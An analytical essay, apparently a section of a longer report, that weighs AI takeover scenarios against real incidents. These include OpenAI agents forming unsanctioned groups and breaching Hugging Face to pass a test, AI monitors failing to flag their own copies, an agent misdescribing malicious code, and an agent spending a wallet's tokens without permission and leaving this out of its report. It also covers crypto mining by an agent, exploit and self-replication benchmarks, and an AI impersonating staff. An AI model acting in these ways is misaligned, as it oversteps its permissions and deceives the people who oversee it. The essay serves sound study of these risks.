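The independent investigation had serious limits, most of which the investigators disclosed themselves. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Nearly everything they examined dates from 7 to 13 July, so what is known about the earlier message boards and the events of 19 July comes mainly from OpenAI. They could not question the main model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers. They also did not examine how training produced the behaviour.

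OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report and limited them to 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment, but the investigators used free access to OpenAI's models that they valued at about $400,000. They write that the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also admit they worried, while drafting, that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

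Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions the company gave the agents. This omission matters less because the investigators confirm that the instructions allowed only the intended method.

The logs were also too long for people to read unaided. They comprised about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. The copies made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a misleading description, and the copy reviewing the case did not make the deception clear. A second copy's review suggested that the first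 might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have. The case is the closest on record to the guard in Karnofsky's bank, because people had assigned an AI to check on its own copies and on a related model. It suggests that an AI monitor can fail without conspiring if it shares the idea of what counts as permission held by the AIs it checks.

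These weaknesses leave more doubt about the agents' motives than about the scale of what they did. The investigators had the message board's contents and could trace well over 95% of its activity to agents in their transcripts. Hugging Face had independently detected the intrusion before it knew who was responsible.

### A warning shot or a training fault

A warning shot is a harmful but limited incident that shows a larger danger before it arrives. OpenAI calls this incident a warning shot, and Cotra thinks it "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". In her view, it differs from earlier cheating by AIs, which usually involved one agent and lasted minutes or hours, because these agents pursued projects over days. They also collected access and tools that they expected to be generally useful, and accepted losses to benefit one another.

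Cotra says she used the word "clearest" because the agents were so careless about people. She suspects this was an accident, since the agents had based their idea of the grader on a published paper. If the paper had described human reviewers, she thinks they would probably have launched equally elaborate projects to deceive humans. Nobody has tested this, and outsiders can't because they have no access to the main model.

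A more ordinary reading is that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do, and that security was lax. The computer scientist Vishal Misra, in the Associated Press, and the technology blog Techdirt have argued this. OpenAI's findings give this reading considerable support. The company trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes that they generalised from this to communicating through channels of their own. In rare cases, its training then rewarded them for doing so. During one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

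On 12 May, an agent in training sent the first known message of this kind, asking other agents for a protein database file that its task required but OpenAI had not made available. That task had nothing to do with hacking, which suggests that impossible tasks mattered more than the subject of the test. An OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, weeks before the attack. After the incident, OpenAI found that running its models with the instructions and software used in its products could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure during the same test more than a hundredfold.

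Tracing the behaviour to training does not make it harmless, since the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario also do what their training taught them. The two readings mostly agree on the facts and differ mainly on what happens next. If the ordinary reading is right, OpenAI should be able to make such episodes rare by removing impossible tasks, rewarding agents that stop and ask, and monitoring its tests. Cotra also favours fixing the training, but calls it a "losing battle" to concentrate on securing test environments, because more capable agents with the same motives will keep finding gaps. If a later generation of models still formed unsanctioned groups after the improved training, that would be strong evidence for the more worrying view.

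On either reading, the agents took credentials and internet access to pass a test, not to gain power for its own sake. This fits Karnofsky's argument that such things are useful for almost any task. But the agents' goals mostly did not extend beyond the test. Cotra believes that during the week she studied, they lacked the access needed to launch more copies of themselves, and that they would probably have launched them if they had found an easy way. The second claim is an informed guess.

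### Whether the means of trust would also help people

An older objection to AI conspiracies is that the AIs would struggle to trust each other. Two AIs that both want to betray their owners need some way to verify this about each other, such as inspecting each other's inner workings, comparing records of past behaviour or making promises they cannot break. People could use the same methods to find out which AIs are disloyal. If no such methods exist, an AI cannot tell a fellow conspirator from an investigator posing as one, so people can set traps.

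The agents in July largely ignored this problem and never solved it. Anyone with access to the board could post under any name, and most agents took messages at face value. OpenAI describes one agent that recognised it had no authority to attack Hugging Face and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Some agents began signing their messages so that others could confirm the sender, but only on 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

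So the objection overestimates how much trust AIs need before they cooperate, at least when they are copies of one model. These agents had similar habits and problems. Their tasks did not conflict, so none stood to gain by betraying the rest. Patel makes the related point that a thousand copies of one model are in effect more like one person than a crowd, and that human society gets some of its checks and balances from people growing up separately.

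The other half of the objection is stronger. Groups of agents this credulous are easy to infiltrate, and since the agents mostly obeyed each other's calls to pause or stop, a person who posted such a call might well have slowed them down. OpenAI is now building training exercises that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This should make it harder for groups to form spontaneously, but it could also make the groups that do form harder for people to deceive.

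People could also monitor the agents more easily because the agents wrote out their reasoning in readable language and rarely tried to disguise it. OpenAI says that the monitoring it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had such monitors in July too, but was not running them on these tests. The objection is right that people can check on AIs, but it relies too heavily on people doing so.

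Trust is much harder for a thief and a guard than it was for these agents. The guard's task is to stop the thief, and its developer has presumably rewarded it for raising alarms. A proposal to open the vault could easily be a test. The guard would join in only if it valued some other aim more than doing its job well, and if it was confident that the thief would keep its side of the bargain once it had the money. The incident offers no example of AIs overcoming such a conflict of interest.

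That makes the choice of guard important. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel suggests that an independently developed model would be more likely to report a conspiracy than another copy of the conspirator. Cotra doubts that open models could keep the most advanced ones in check, because they are so much less capable. A bank could address this problem by buying its guard from a rival developer whose models are about as capable as the likely thief's.

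### What collusion between rival developers' models would look like

The incident is strong evidence that copies of one model will work together against instructions. It is also some evidence that different models from one company will do so, since GPT-5.6 Sol joined a group made up mostly of another model's copies. However, the two models probably learned some of the same habits about working with other agents. Neither Wijk and colleagues nor OpenAI identifies any participant from a rival developer.

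The investigators briefly mention that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, so the tendency is not unique to OpenAI. In principle, models from two developers could each look for other agents to communicate with and find each other. But the reports describe separate groups at each company, so they are not evidence of a group that spans companies.

Pricing software is a partial precedent for cooperation between systems at different companies. Hammond and colleagues discuss German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after competing stations adopted such software. Programs working for rival businesses can apparently raise prices without anyone telling them to collude. But each pricing program serves its own employer at the customers' expense, whereas a guard that helps a thief works against its employer, so the petrol stations are a poor guide to what would happen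 at the bank.

Convincing evidence that separate AI systems would work together against instructions would have to involve models trained by different developers and working for different owners. At least one model would have to act against its own owner, such as by letting a transfer through or leaving something out of a report, and do so because the other model was involved. Investigators would also need to rule out that a model guarding against theft missed it, or followed the thieving model's instructions as it would have followed any confident stranger's. That last failure would be gullibility rather than disloyalty, and would need a different remedy.

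Before any crime occurs, researchers could test whether an AI guard favors other AIs. They could show the guard the same simulated thefts many times, varying only whether the apparent thief is a person, a copy of the guard or a rival's model, and whether the thief sends the guard a message. If the guard let AIs through more often than people, even when they sent no message, that would show a preference for AIs. If it let a rival's model through as readily as its own copies, Karnofsky's bank theft scenario would be considerably more plausible. Neither account of the July incident reports anything close to such a finding.

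## Whether theft could pay for a takeover

Suppose the bank's AIs help the thief and the theft succeeds. In Karnofsky's story, the AIs divide the money so that each can pursue its own aims. For almost any aim, computers would probably be the most useful thing to buy. An AI runs on hardware that somebody else owns, and money would let it rent more hardware away from its developers' oversight and run extra copies of itself there. It could also buy property, such as the servers and factories that appear later in the story, and pay people to do what software can't, like replacing a failed part or pressuring an official.

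To last, such an AI would have to keep paying its bills. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on AI agents that might fund themselves, gives the break-even condition. Over a given period, expected revenue must at least cover operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C_model + C_tools + C_servers + C_fees + C_retries

The agent would have to pay for running the model, outside tools, servers, storage, transaction fees and repeated attempts after failures. Stolen money can cover these costs until it runs out, while a business can cover them indefinitely. Neither stops whoever runs the server from switching the agent off. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, makes the same point against companies that advertise cryptocurrency wallets as a way to make AI agents autonomous. A wallet conveniently lets an agent pay without asking a person each time, but it doesn't make the agent independent.

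### Which sources of money need hiding

80,000 Hours lists several ways an advanced AI could get money. It could steal, become very good at investing or high-speed trading, sell products and services, or gain influence over wealthy people and organisations.

An AI that steals money has to move it before anyone blocks the transfer, then keep it from people who know it is gone. By contrast, it could trade or sell services openly. At most, it would have to hide who decides how to spend the proceeds, and it would not have to hide that if its owners let it reinvest them. Gifts may need the least concealment, since a rich admirer can lawfully pay to keep an AI running, though the AI might have to hide how it won the admirer over.

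Theft is therefore the most conspicuous source of money, and an AI that could earn as much lawfully would have little reason to steal. In Carlsmith's comparison, a lawful income raises the value of the peaceful alternative to takeover. Scams can be less conspicuous than other theft because they spread the loss over many victims, and no single victim may lose enough to prompt a large investigation. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, researchers at METR thought that rogue agents could earn significant sums in existing scam markets. They still gave lower priority to a specific test threshold for this threat and concentrated on measuring general autonomy.

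### What AI systems have done with money

AI agents have earned very little from honest work so far. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) put six AI agents on the open internet for about 12 weeks, up to mid-June 2026. The agents had long-term memories and a starting balance of $600 to cover their running costs, and an agent that used up its budget counted as dead. None earned enough to keep running beyond the $600, so from 9 May the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. The agents' first earnings came in June, when a stranger paid $5, equal to about eight hours of the allowance, for a book of essays that one of them had compiled.

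The researchers had removed a standing instruction not to seek resources or preserve themselves, so the agents' poor results were not due to obeying it. They attribute the results to the agents' weakness at finding worthwhile work for themselves and to websites that require phone numbers and proof of being human. They also note that the same kind of model does much better when someone gives it a problem to solve. An agent instructed to make money might therefore have earned more, and developers have since released stronger models.

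In another case, on 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and could not get the free tokens it needed to test it. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model spent tokens from a funded wallet without permission. The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value. The model also left the spending out of its report, according to *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026). Its apparent motive is close to that of Karnofsky's early thieves, who steal because it helps with the task. The omission is harder to interpret, because a model summarising its work leaves out many details it has no reason to hide.

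The best-known case concerns computing power. Anyone who controls enough chips can earn money by mining cryptocurrency, which means performing calculations for its network in return for coins. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the development of ROME, an AI agent from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. When a firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, the developers first suspected an intruder or a faulty setting. But the violations recurred over several runs and coincided with episodes in which an agent was executing code. The developers concluded that the agent had diverted some of their chips to mining, although its instructions did not call for mining and its tasks did not require it. They do not report how much computing power it used, for how long, or how much it earned, if anything.

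The story reached the wider press in March 2026 through reports such as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). A statement presented as the team's follow-up then circulated online with a more mundane explanation. According to it, the model was investigating unusual processor use during a security audit and simulated a miner in an isolated environment so that it had a suspicious process to examine. That is hard to reconcile with the paper, in which the agent reached beyond its intended boundaries. It is also somewhat unclear which model was responsible, because the incident is described in a section of the paper on preparing training data, some of which came from other models. The case is decent evidence that agents do costly things nobody requested, but weak evidence that any of them wanted money.

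### What tests show about ability

In a project that Anthropic supported in late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues used simulations to measure how much AI could steal if told to. The targets were smart contracts, which are programs that automatically hold and move money on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). The researchers first collected 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten AI models together exploited 207 of them, for a simulated total of $550.1 million.

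That total is inflated, because the models may have read about many of the real thefts during training. When the researchers counted only contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended, the total fell to $4.6 million, 92% of it from two contracts. They then tried two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The models found two flaws worth $3,694 altogether. Running one of them, GPT-5, on all the contracts cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218.

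People also found both flaws. Four days after the models found one of them, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money exposed by the other and returned it to its owners.

The trend was more alarming than the totals, because simulated takings had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year. At that pace, $4.6 million would become $1.5 billion in about 11 months. However, Xiao and colleagues expected the doubling to level off, and they found that the takings depended mainly on how much money a contract held. A more skilful model could empty more contracts but couldn't take more than they contained. The simulation also didn't require the models to keep or spend the money.

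*RepliBench*, a set of 20 tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers some of those later steps. It measures the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet, including getting money and computing power. In early 2025, models could handle cryptocurrency payments and navigate cloud providers' websites. They talked some simulated people into giving them money, but failed completely at a simulated identity check of the kind banks require. AISI inferred that they would struggle to use ordinary finance without human helpers, but expected better image generation to weaken that barrier.

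On 11 of these tests, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025, though AISI still thought models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at setting up copies on new machines and keeping access to them. This suggests that an AI would get resources more easily than it would keep them.

An AI might also take over computers directly instead of stealing money. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that in tests by the security lab Palisade Research, agents' success rate at breaking into other machines and running copies of themselves there rose from 6% to 81% in a year. These agents were following explicit instructions, and Live in the Future points out that the target machines had no intrusion prevention.

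An AI may find it most convenient to use the computers it already works on, where its employer pays for the chips and electricity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* attributes the motive to training that rewards models for pursuing their tasks aggressively, by whatever means they can find.

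### The robbery from the bank's side

Financial supervisors have worried about banks' dependence on shared AI, though mostly for reasons other than conspiracy. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. It warned that relying heavily on a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and ready-made models makes banks vulnerable if they have few alternatives. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks at once. The committee also expected AI to strengthen both cyberattacks and the defences against them.

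In a survey published in November 2024 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a third of the financial firms that responded were using AI to detect fraud. The three most common model suppliers made up 44% of all those that firms named. But only 2% of the uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions.

Some of these figures make the bank theft more plausible, and others make it less so. If one developer supplies both the thief and the guards at several banks, the theft begins to resemble the July incident, in which copies of one model readily worked together. The guards would also share any flaws. But a guard can switch off a security system only if it has been given that power, and in 2024 very few firms gave AI that sort of independence. Much fraud detection also consists of statistical models that score transactions, and these could not join a conspiracy because they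 cannot communicate with other agents. The bank theft would become much more plausible if supervisors found several large banks where agents from one developer could both release payments and turn off the alarms.

A large theft can go unnoticed for days, and noticing it promptly may not get the money back. These are two answers to one of Karnofsky's readers, who objected that a robbed bank will notice the missing money. 80,000 Hours cites a theft of $624 million from the Ronin Network, a cryptocurrency platform, that went unnoticed for six days. In the largest known digital theft, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. Bybit announced the loss the same day, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea within a week. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that investigators had lost track of about 28% of the money and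 that less than 4% was frozen.

Still, the objection is stronger against an AI robbing a bank than these cases suggest. An ordinary bank transfer passes through other institutions, which keep their own records and can often freeze the money, whereas nobody can simply reverse most cryptocurrency payments. Switching off one bank's alarm doesn't change the records at the bank that receives the transfer. North Korea also has territory where foreign police can't make arrests, while an AI thief would have to run on somebody's machines. Spending the money on computers would leave a trail to those computers, and if investigators found a rented server, they could ask its owner to disconnect it.

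Karnofsky's story still works if the theft becomes known, as long as people don't recover the money in time. Preventing recovery would probably be harder for an AI than it was for North Korea.

### One theft beside one data centre

The Bybit theft, the largest digital theft in history, took about $1.5 billion. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital put the development cost of Hyperion, a data centre campus in Louisiana, at about $27 billion. That covers the buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and networking, but not the AI chips. Even if an AI kept every dollar it stole, it would need 18 thefts the size of Bybit to pay for Hyperion, and more money to buy the chips.

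The same sum goes much further if the AI rents. At the $15 a day per agent that Masumori and colleagues allowed, $1.5 billion would keep about 274,000 agents running for a year. Those agents were modest and spent much of their time idle, and more capable ones would cost more. But even $1.5 million would pay for about 270 of the modest agents for a year, enough to give an unsupervised group a serious start.

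Theft is much less promising as a route to dominance. Each large robbery would prompt banks and exchanges to improve their defences, making later robberies harder. To build its own data centre, the AI would also need building permits, a grid connection and a chip supplier, and the people involved might ask where the money came from. If it rented instead, it would depend on owners who could cut off its access.

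The strongest new evidence for this part of the scenario would be a case in which an AI took real money without being told to, kept it for months while the owner tried to recover it, and spent it on keeping itself running. Every known case lacks at least two of these features. An AI that already controlled a large company's budget would not need to do any of these things.

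## How companies and governments could come to be run by AI

A company might simply give an AI control of its budget, so the AI would not have to steal anything. Firms often delegate decisions to software, mostly without harm, so it helps to have a way to judge how much control they have given up. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They add that it depends on whose control is in question, and at what level. For example, an owner who wants only a dividend may get it every year and still have no say in what the firm sells.

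### Four degrees of control in an invented firm

A garden-furniture wholesaler with 60 employees might start asking an AI how much stock to order. The firm's buyer compares the AI's forecast with her own and orders what she thinks best. At this stage **the AI advises**. The buyer could do the job without it, and she can tell when it is wrong because she makes her own forecast.

After a year the AI's forecasts have beaten hers, so the owner has it write the orders and asks her to approve them. Ordering is now so easy that the firm buys in smaller lots, and her queue grows from 20 orders a day to 200, which leaves her less than two and a half minutes for each in an eight-hour day. **The AI decides and a person signs**, though her signature still matters if she stops bad orders. But she has to write an explanation to reject an order and only has to click to approve one.

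Then she retires. A competitor has cut its prices by 5% after letting AI deal directly with suppliers, so the owner hands supplier dealings to AI too instead of replacing her. The AI negotiates with the suppliers' AIs, revises contracts every few days and writes the reports the owner uses to judge its work. **The AI makes the decisions and nobody can check them**, although the owner still has every password and legal power.

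Finally the owner dies and leaves the firm to children who live abroad and want an income. They appoint **a human front**, a director who signs whatever the AI sends him, tells the bank the decisions are his own, and draws a salary. The fronts in Karnofsky's story act because of bribes or threats, but an easy, well-paid job might work just as well.

The owner had a sensible reason for each move. The riskiest was probably the decision not to replace the buyer, because it left nobody at the firm who knew enough to object. Even so, this is not yet a takeover, because the heirs can still sell the firm or switch to another AI.

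### What happened when AI ran real businesses

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic ran the project with Andon Labs, a start-up that gives AI agents real businesses to run. The shop lost money at first, partly because staff talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. In the second phase, newer models with better tools largely eliminated the loss-making weeks, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was making Claude follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting them.

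Anthropic also installed a second AI as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both AIs ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Together they nearly agreed to a contract for future delivery of onions, a kind of deal that US law has banned since 1958. The shopkeeper also announced that a member of staff had been elected the real chief executive, based on votes nobody had shown it. People had to fix these mistakes, and the shopkeeper could not pay for stock without going through a human.

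Andon Labs wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from its staff. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that by June 2026 the company's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, doubted that people could do much better than AI at running a vending machine. Petersson conceded that businesses with baristas, contractors and city regulators were messier.

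Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026 and put an AI called Mona in charge, with very messy results. Mona arranged the electricity, obtained permits for outdoor seating and advertised for staff. It also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu required, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Andon Labs attributed this to the model's limited memory, which made Mona forget old orders. By June, the café's initial 300,000 kronor had shrunk to 18,486, according to *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026). Andon Labs had by then replaced Google's Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but Mona was still capable of booking a 150-person event without telling the staff.

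One-time setup costs explain much of the café's early loss, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) notes, but they don't explain its position in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days and that running the AI often cost as much as the day's revenue or more.

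Within two weeks, Mona had impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. It may only have been trying to get some paperwork through. But for judging a takeover, this failure matters more than the losses, because an AI that writes to officials under an employee's name has in effect acquired a human front without having to bribe or threaten anyone.

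In San Francisco, Andon Labs gave another AI, Luna, $100,000 to open a shop. Five months later, $60,000 was left, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). SFGate's reporter complained that people still had to "rubber stamp" Luna's decisions. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist.

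Luna's most publicised decision shows how hard it can be to tell who is in charge. In August 2026 it recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote itself. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) points out that people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Whether the AI was advising or deciding depends on whether those reviewers would have refused a bad recommendation. This case doesn't show whether they would have, because most human managers would probably have dismissed the worker too.

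Some experiments remove the reviewer altogether. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents haggled over employees' belongings and closed the deals without consulting the owners. In *MiniCorp*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a simulated online retailer in which AI agents fill all the roles, and customers and competitors react to what they do. The agents coordinated and adapted to the market. They also kept experimenting with advertising despite weak early returns, but the researchers gave them explicit long-term guidance for this. In Chin and colleagues' terms, people were still setting an important goal.

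These trials are small, and Andon Labs benefits from the publicity whether its shops succeed or fail. The results suggest that general-purpose AI can do most of a manager's individual tasks but still struggles to combine them into a profitable business with premises and staff. This weakness protects people, because owners rarely keep a manager who loses most of their money. The protection may not last if later models get better at running cafés, as newer models did at running the vending machine. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a product that lets anyone hand a business over to its agents.

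Official statistics give little information about how far ordinary firms have gone in handing decisions to AI. Albania's government, for instance, reports that only 9% of the country's firms use AI (Media and Information Agency, *Forumi i Dytë i Inovacionit*, 2026), but a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot and a firm that follows a chatbot's instructions would both count as users. The British survey of financial firms was more useful because it asked how many uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions. It would be even more useful to ask who overruled the AI in the past year, and how often.

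### What company law requires

Company law generally requires at least one human director. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person, which rules out both software and other companies. Britain requires at least one director to be a natural person and obliges all directors to exercise independent judgment. They may take advice, presumably including an AI's, but they remain responsible for their decisions.

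A business can advertise an AI as its owner even when people and companies hold the legal responsibilities. The website of Andon Market, Luna's shop, calls it San Francisco's first "AI-owned" boutique and attributes a motto to "Luna, Owner". But Andon Labs' founders signed the lease, and Lichtenberg reports that the company, not the AI, formally employs the staff.

Lawyers disagree about whether an AI could avoid the rules by using a less strictly regulated kind of company. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that, under some US states' laws, a person could set up a limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow software, and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. Critics reply that these laws generally dissolve a company with no members, and that courts would be unlikely to tolerate the arrangement.

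The dispute matters less than it seems to, because an AI can run a company through a human director who follows its instructions. Registrars can easily confirm that a director exists, but not that he makes his own decisions. British law imposes duties on a "shadow director", a person whose instructions the official directors usually follow, but an AI is not a legal person, so those duties would not apply to it. The director of the furniture firm would be breaching his own duty of independent judgment, and the heirs could sue him for it, but they are unlikely to investigate while they keep receiving dividends.

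### AI in government

Governments can hand control to AI in the same stages. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about water meters, and the councillor who proposed it then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. His colleagues still had an important form of control, because they could read the short text and vote it down. They would have had much less control over a thousand-page bill if they had read only an AI's summary of it. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced plans to use AI to help write and amend its laws.

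Albania went further, at least in name. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would keep corruption out of public tenders. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and operating Diella, so he kept the legal power. A year later he defended the project at the United Nations, saying that his government had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). His government also plans to make AI training compulsory for public officials, according to the Albanian Insider Agency's *Rama shpall planin për AI* (2026). The training could lead officials to rely on AI more, but it could also help them notice its mistakes.

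Albania's AI project, Diella, has drawn criticism. Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania’s AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, alleges that Diella was used to hide an embezzlement scheme.

In Karnofsky's story, AIs may have bought or manipulated a small country's ruling party, whereas in Albania an established prime minister created the AI and gave it a title. If Sula is right, the Albanian AI provides cover for people, rather than people providing cover for AIs. Albania is therefore poor evidence that AIs can capture a state, but better evidence that the public can struggle to find out who makes a decision once an AI officially has a part in it. If an AI ever steered tenders towards its own ends, investigators would have good reason to suspect ordinary corruption first.

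### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control of their institutions even if no AI ever plotted against them. They think companies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well today because people control them deliberately, through means such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't function without people. They think the second reason is easy to underestimate, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't need people.

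The argument begins with the economy. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Businesses make what people want largely because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work, the money goes elsewhere. Each firm still has reason to switch to AI, which can work without rest, is cheap to copy, and comes with few of the taxes and rules that apply to employees. People also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes the switch more necessary. In the paper's simple model, wages rise at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete, so years of rising wages would be weak evidence against the theory.

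States depend on people for taxes, staff and consent. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes from AI companies to a "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar revenue and can give its citizens less attention. A government must also avoid alienating the officials and police who carry out its orders, since they can refuse. AI systems that replaced them might not refuse, and the same concern applies to soldiers. People might keep the right to vote while politicians relied on AI to work out what to enact, how to word it and what existing law meant.

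Culture has also depended on people to spread ideas, so an ideology that ruins its followers has tended to die out with them. That limit weakens if AIs write much of what people read, recommend the rest and provide much of their companionship.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to keep another in check would move the problem instead of solving it. If governments taxed AI companies and shared out the proceeds, for example, citizens who lived on the payments would depend more on the state, just as the state came to depend less on them. Companies enriched by AI could also spend their money on lobbying and on changing public opinion.

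In the milder outcome the paper describes, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but no longer decide where society goes. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this, and that making each AI do what its developers intend would not be enough.

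The weakest part of the argument is the claim that institutions that need people less will serve them less. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived. Pensioners do little paid work but often have a lot of political influence because they vote. Both examples suggest that people can keep deliberate control of institutions without economic leverage. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and police force, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, so neither example shows what happens when an institution needs hardly anyone.

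### How drift and a plot could help each other

Gradual disempowerment is a form of passive loss of control, so it can happen even if every AI involved does exactly what its owner asks. Retraining a disloyal AI would help against a plot, but it would not help the furniture wholesaler, whose AI was loyal throughout.

The passive path would nonetheless make a plot much easier. An AI with aims of its own would need spending power, access and influence over officials, and passive delegation provides all three lawfully. It also removes people who could notice something unusual. The retired buyer might have asked why the firm was suddenly paying for so much computing power, but the director who replaced her in the approval chain doesn't know how much is normal.

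An AI that wanted more authority could also exaggerate its successes or advise its owner that human approval costs too much. To an outsider, this advice would look like any other argument for efficiency, and it might even be correct. The owner's best protection is to ask someone else whether human approval is worth keeping.

Each path could also hide the other. People who see only ordinary delegation may miss an AI that is using it for its own ends. Auditors who look only for disloyal AIs may find none and declare an institution safe even though nobody in it can check its decisions any more. Chin and colleagues similarly argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

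### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts leave out how societies take up technology. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and Kasirzadeh's accumulative one both contain feedback that makes matters worse, but none that slows the process down. In both scenarios, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, which he finds implausible given how often people have fought over new technology. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door while people decide whether to go through it.

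Jedlička also stresses that people respond to what they think is happening. If a bank's customers believe it will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, however sound it was. Similarly, fear of losing control to AI could provoke mass movements, bans or conflict long before any control is lost. He calls such a rupture a "social singularity". Countries might also adopt AI at very different speeds, so humanity would not follow a single path.

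This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline. Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of it by asking whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They argued that those who resist lose out to competitors. A firm that keeps its human buyers loses customers to one that doesn't, and a country that restricts AI fears falling behind its rivals.

A stronger reply to Jedlička is that people could lose their means of resistance. People have often forced companies and governments to change by withholding things such as their labour, taxes or obedience. The theory of gradual disempowerment predicts that these will lose their value. If it is right, the conflicts Jedlička describes would be most effective early on, while institutions still need people. A strike by workers whom AI has already replaced would achieve little. Some of the processes Jedlička lists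 also support his opponents' case, including lock-in, which makes past choices hard to reverse, and people's attachment to AI.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing. If several industries or countries restricted AI decision-making for several years while their competitors did not, and still prospered, the claim that competition overcomes resistance would look much weaker.

### How to tell use from control

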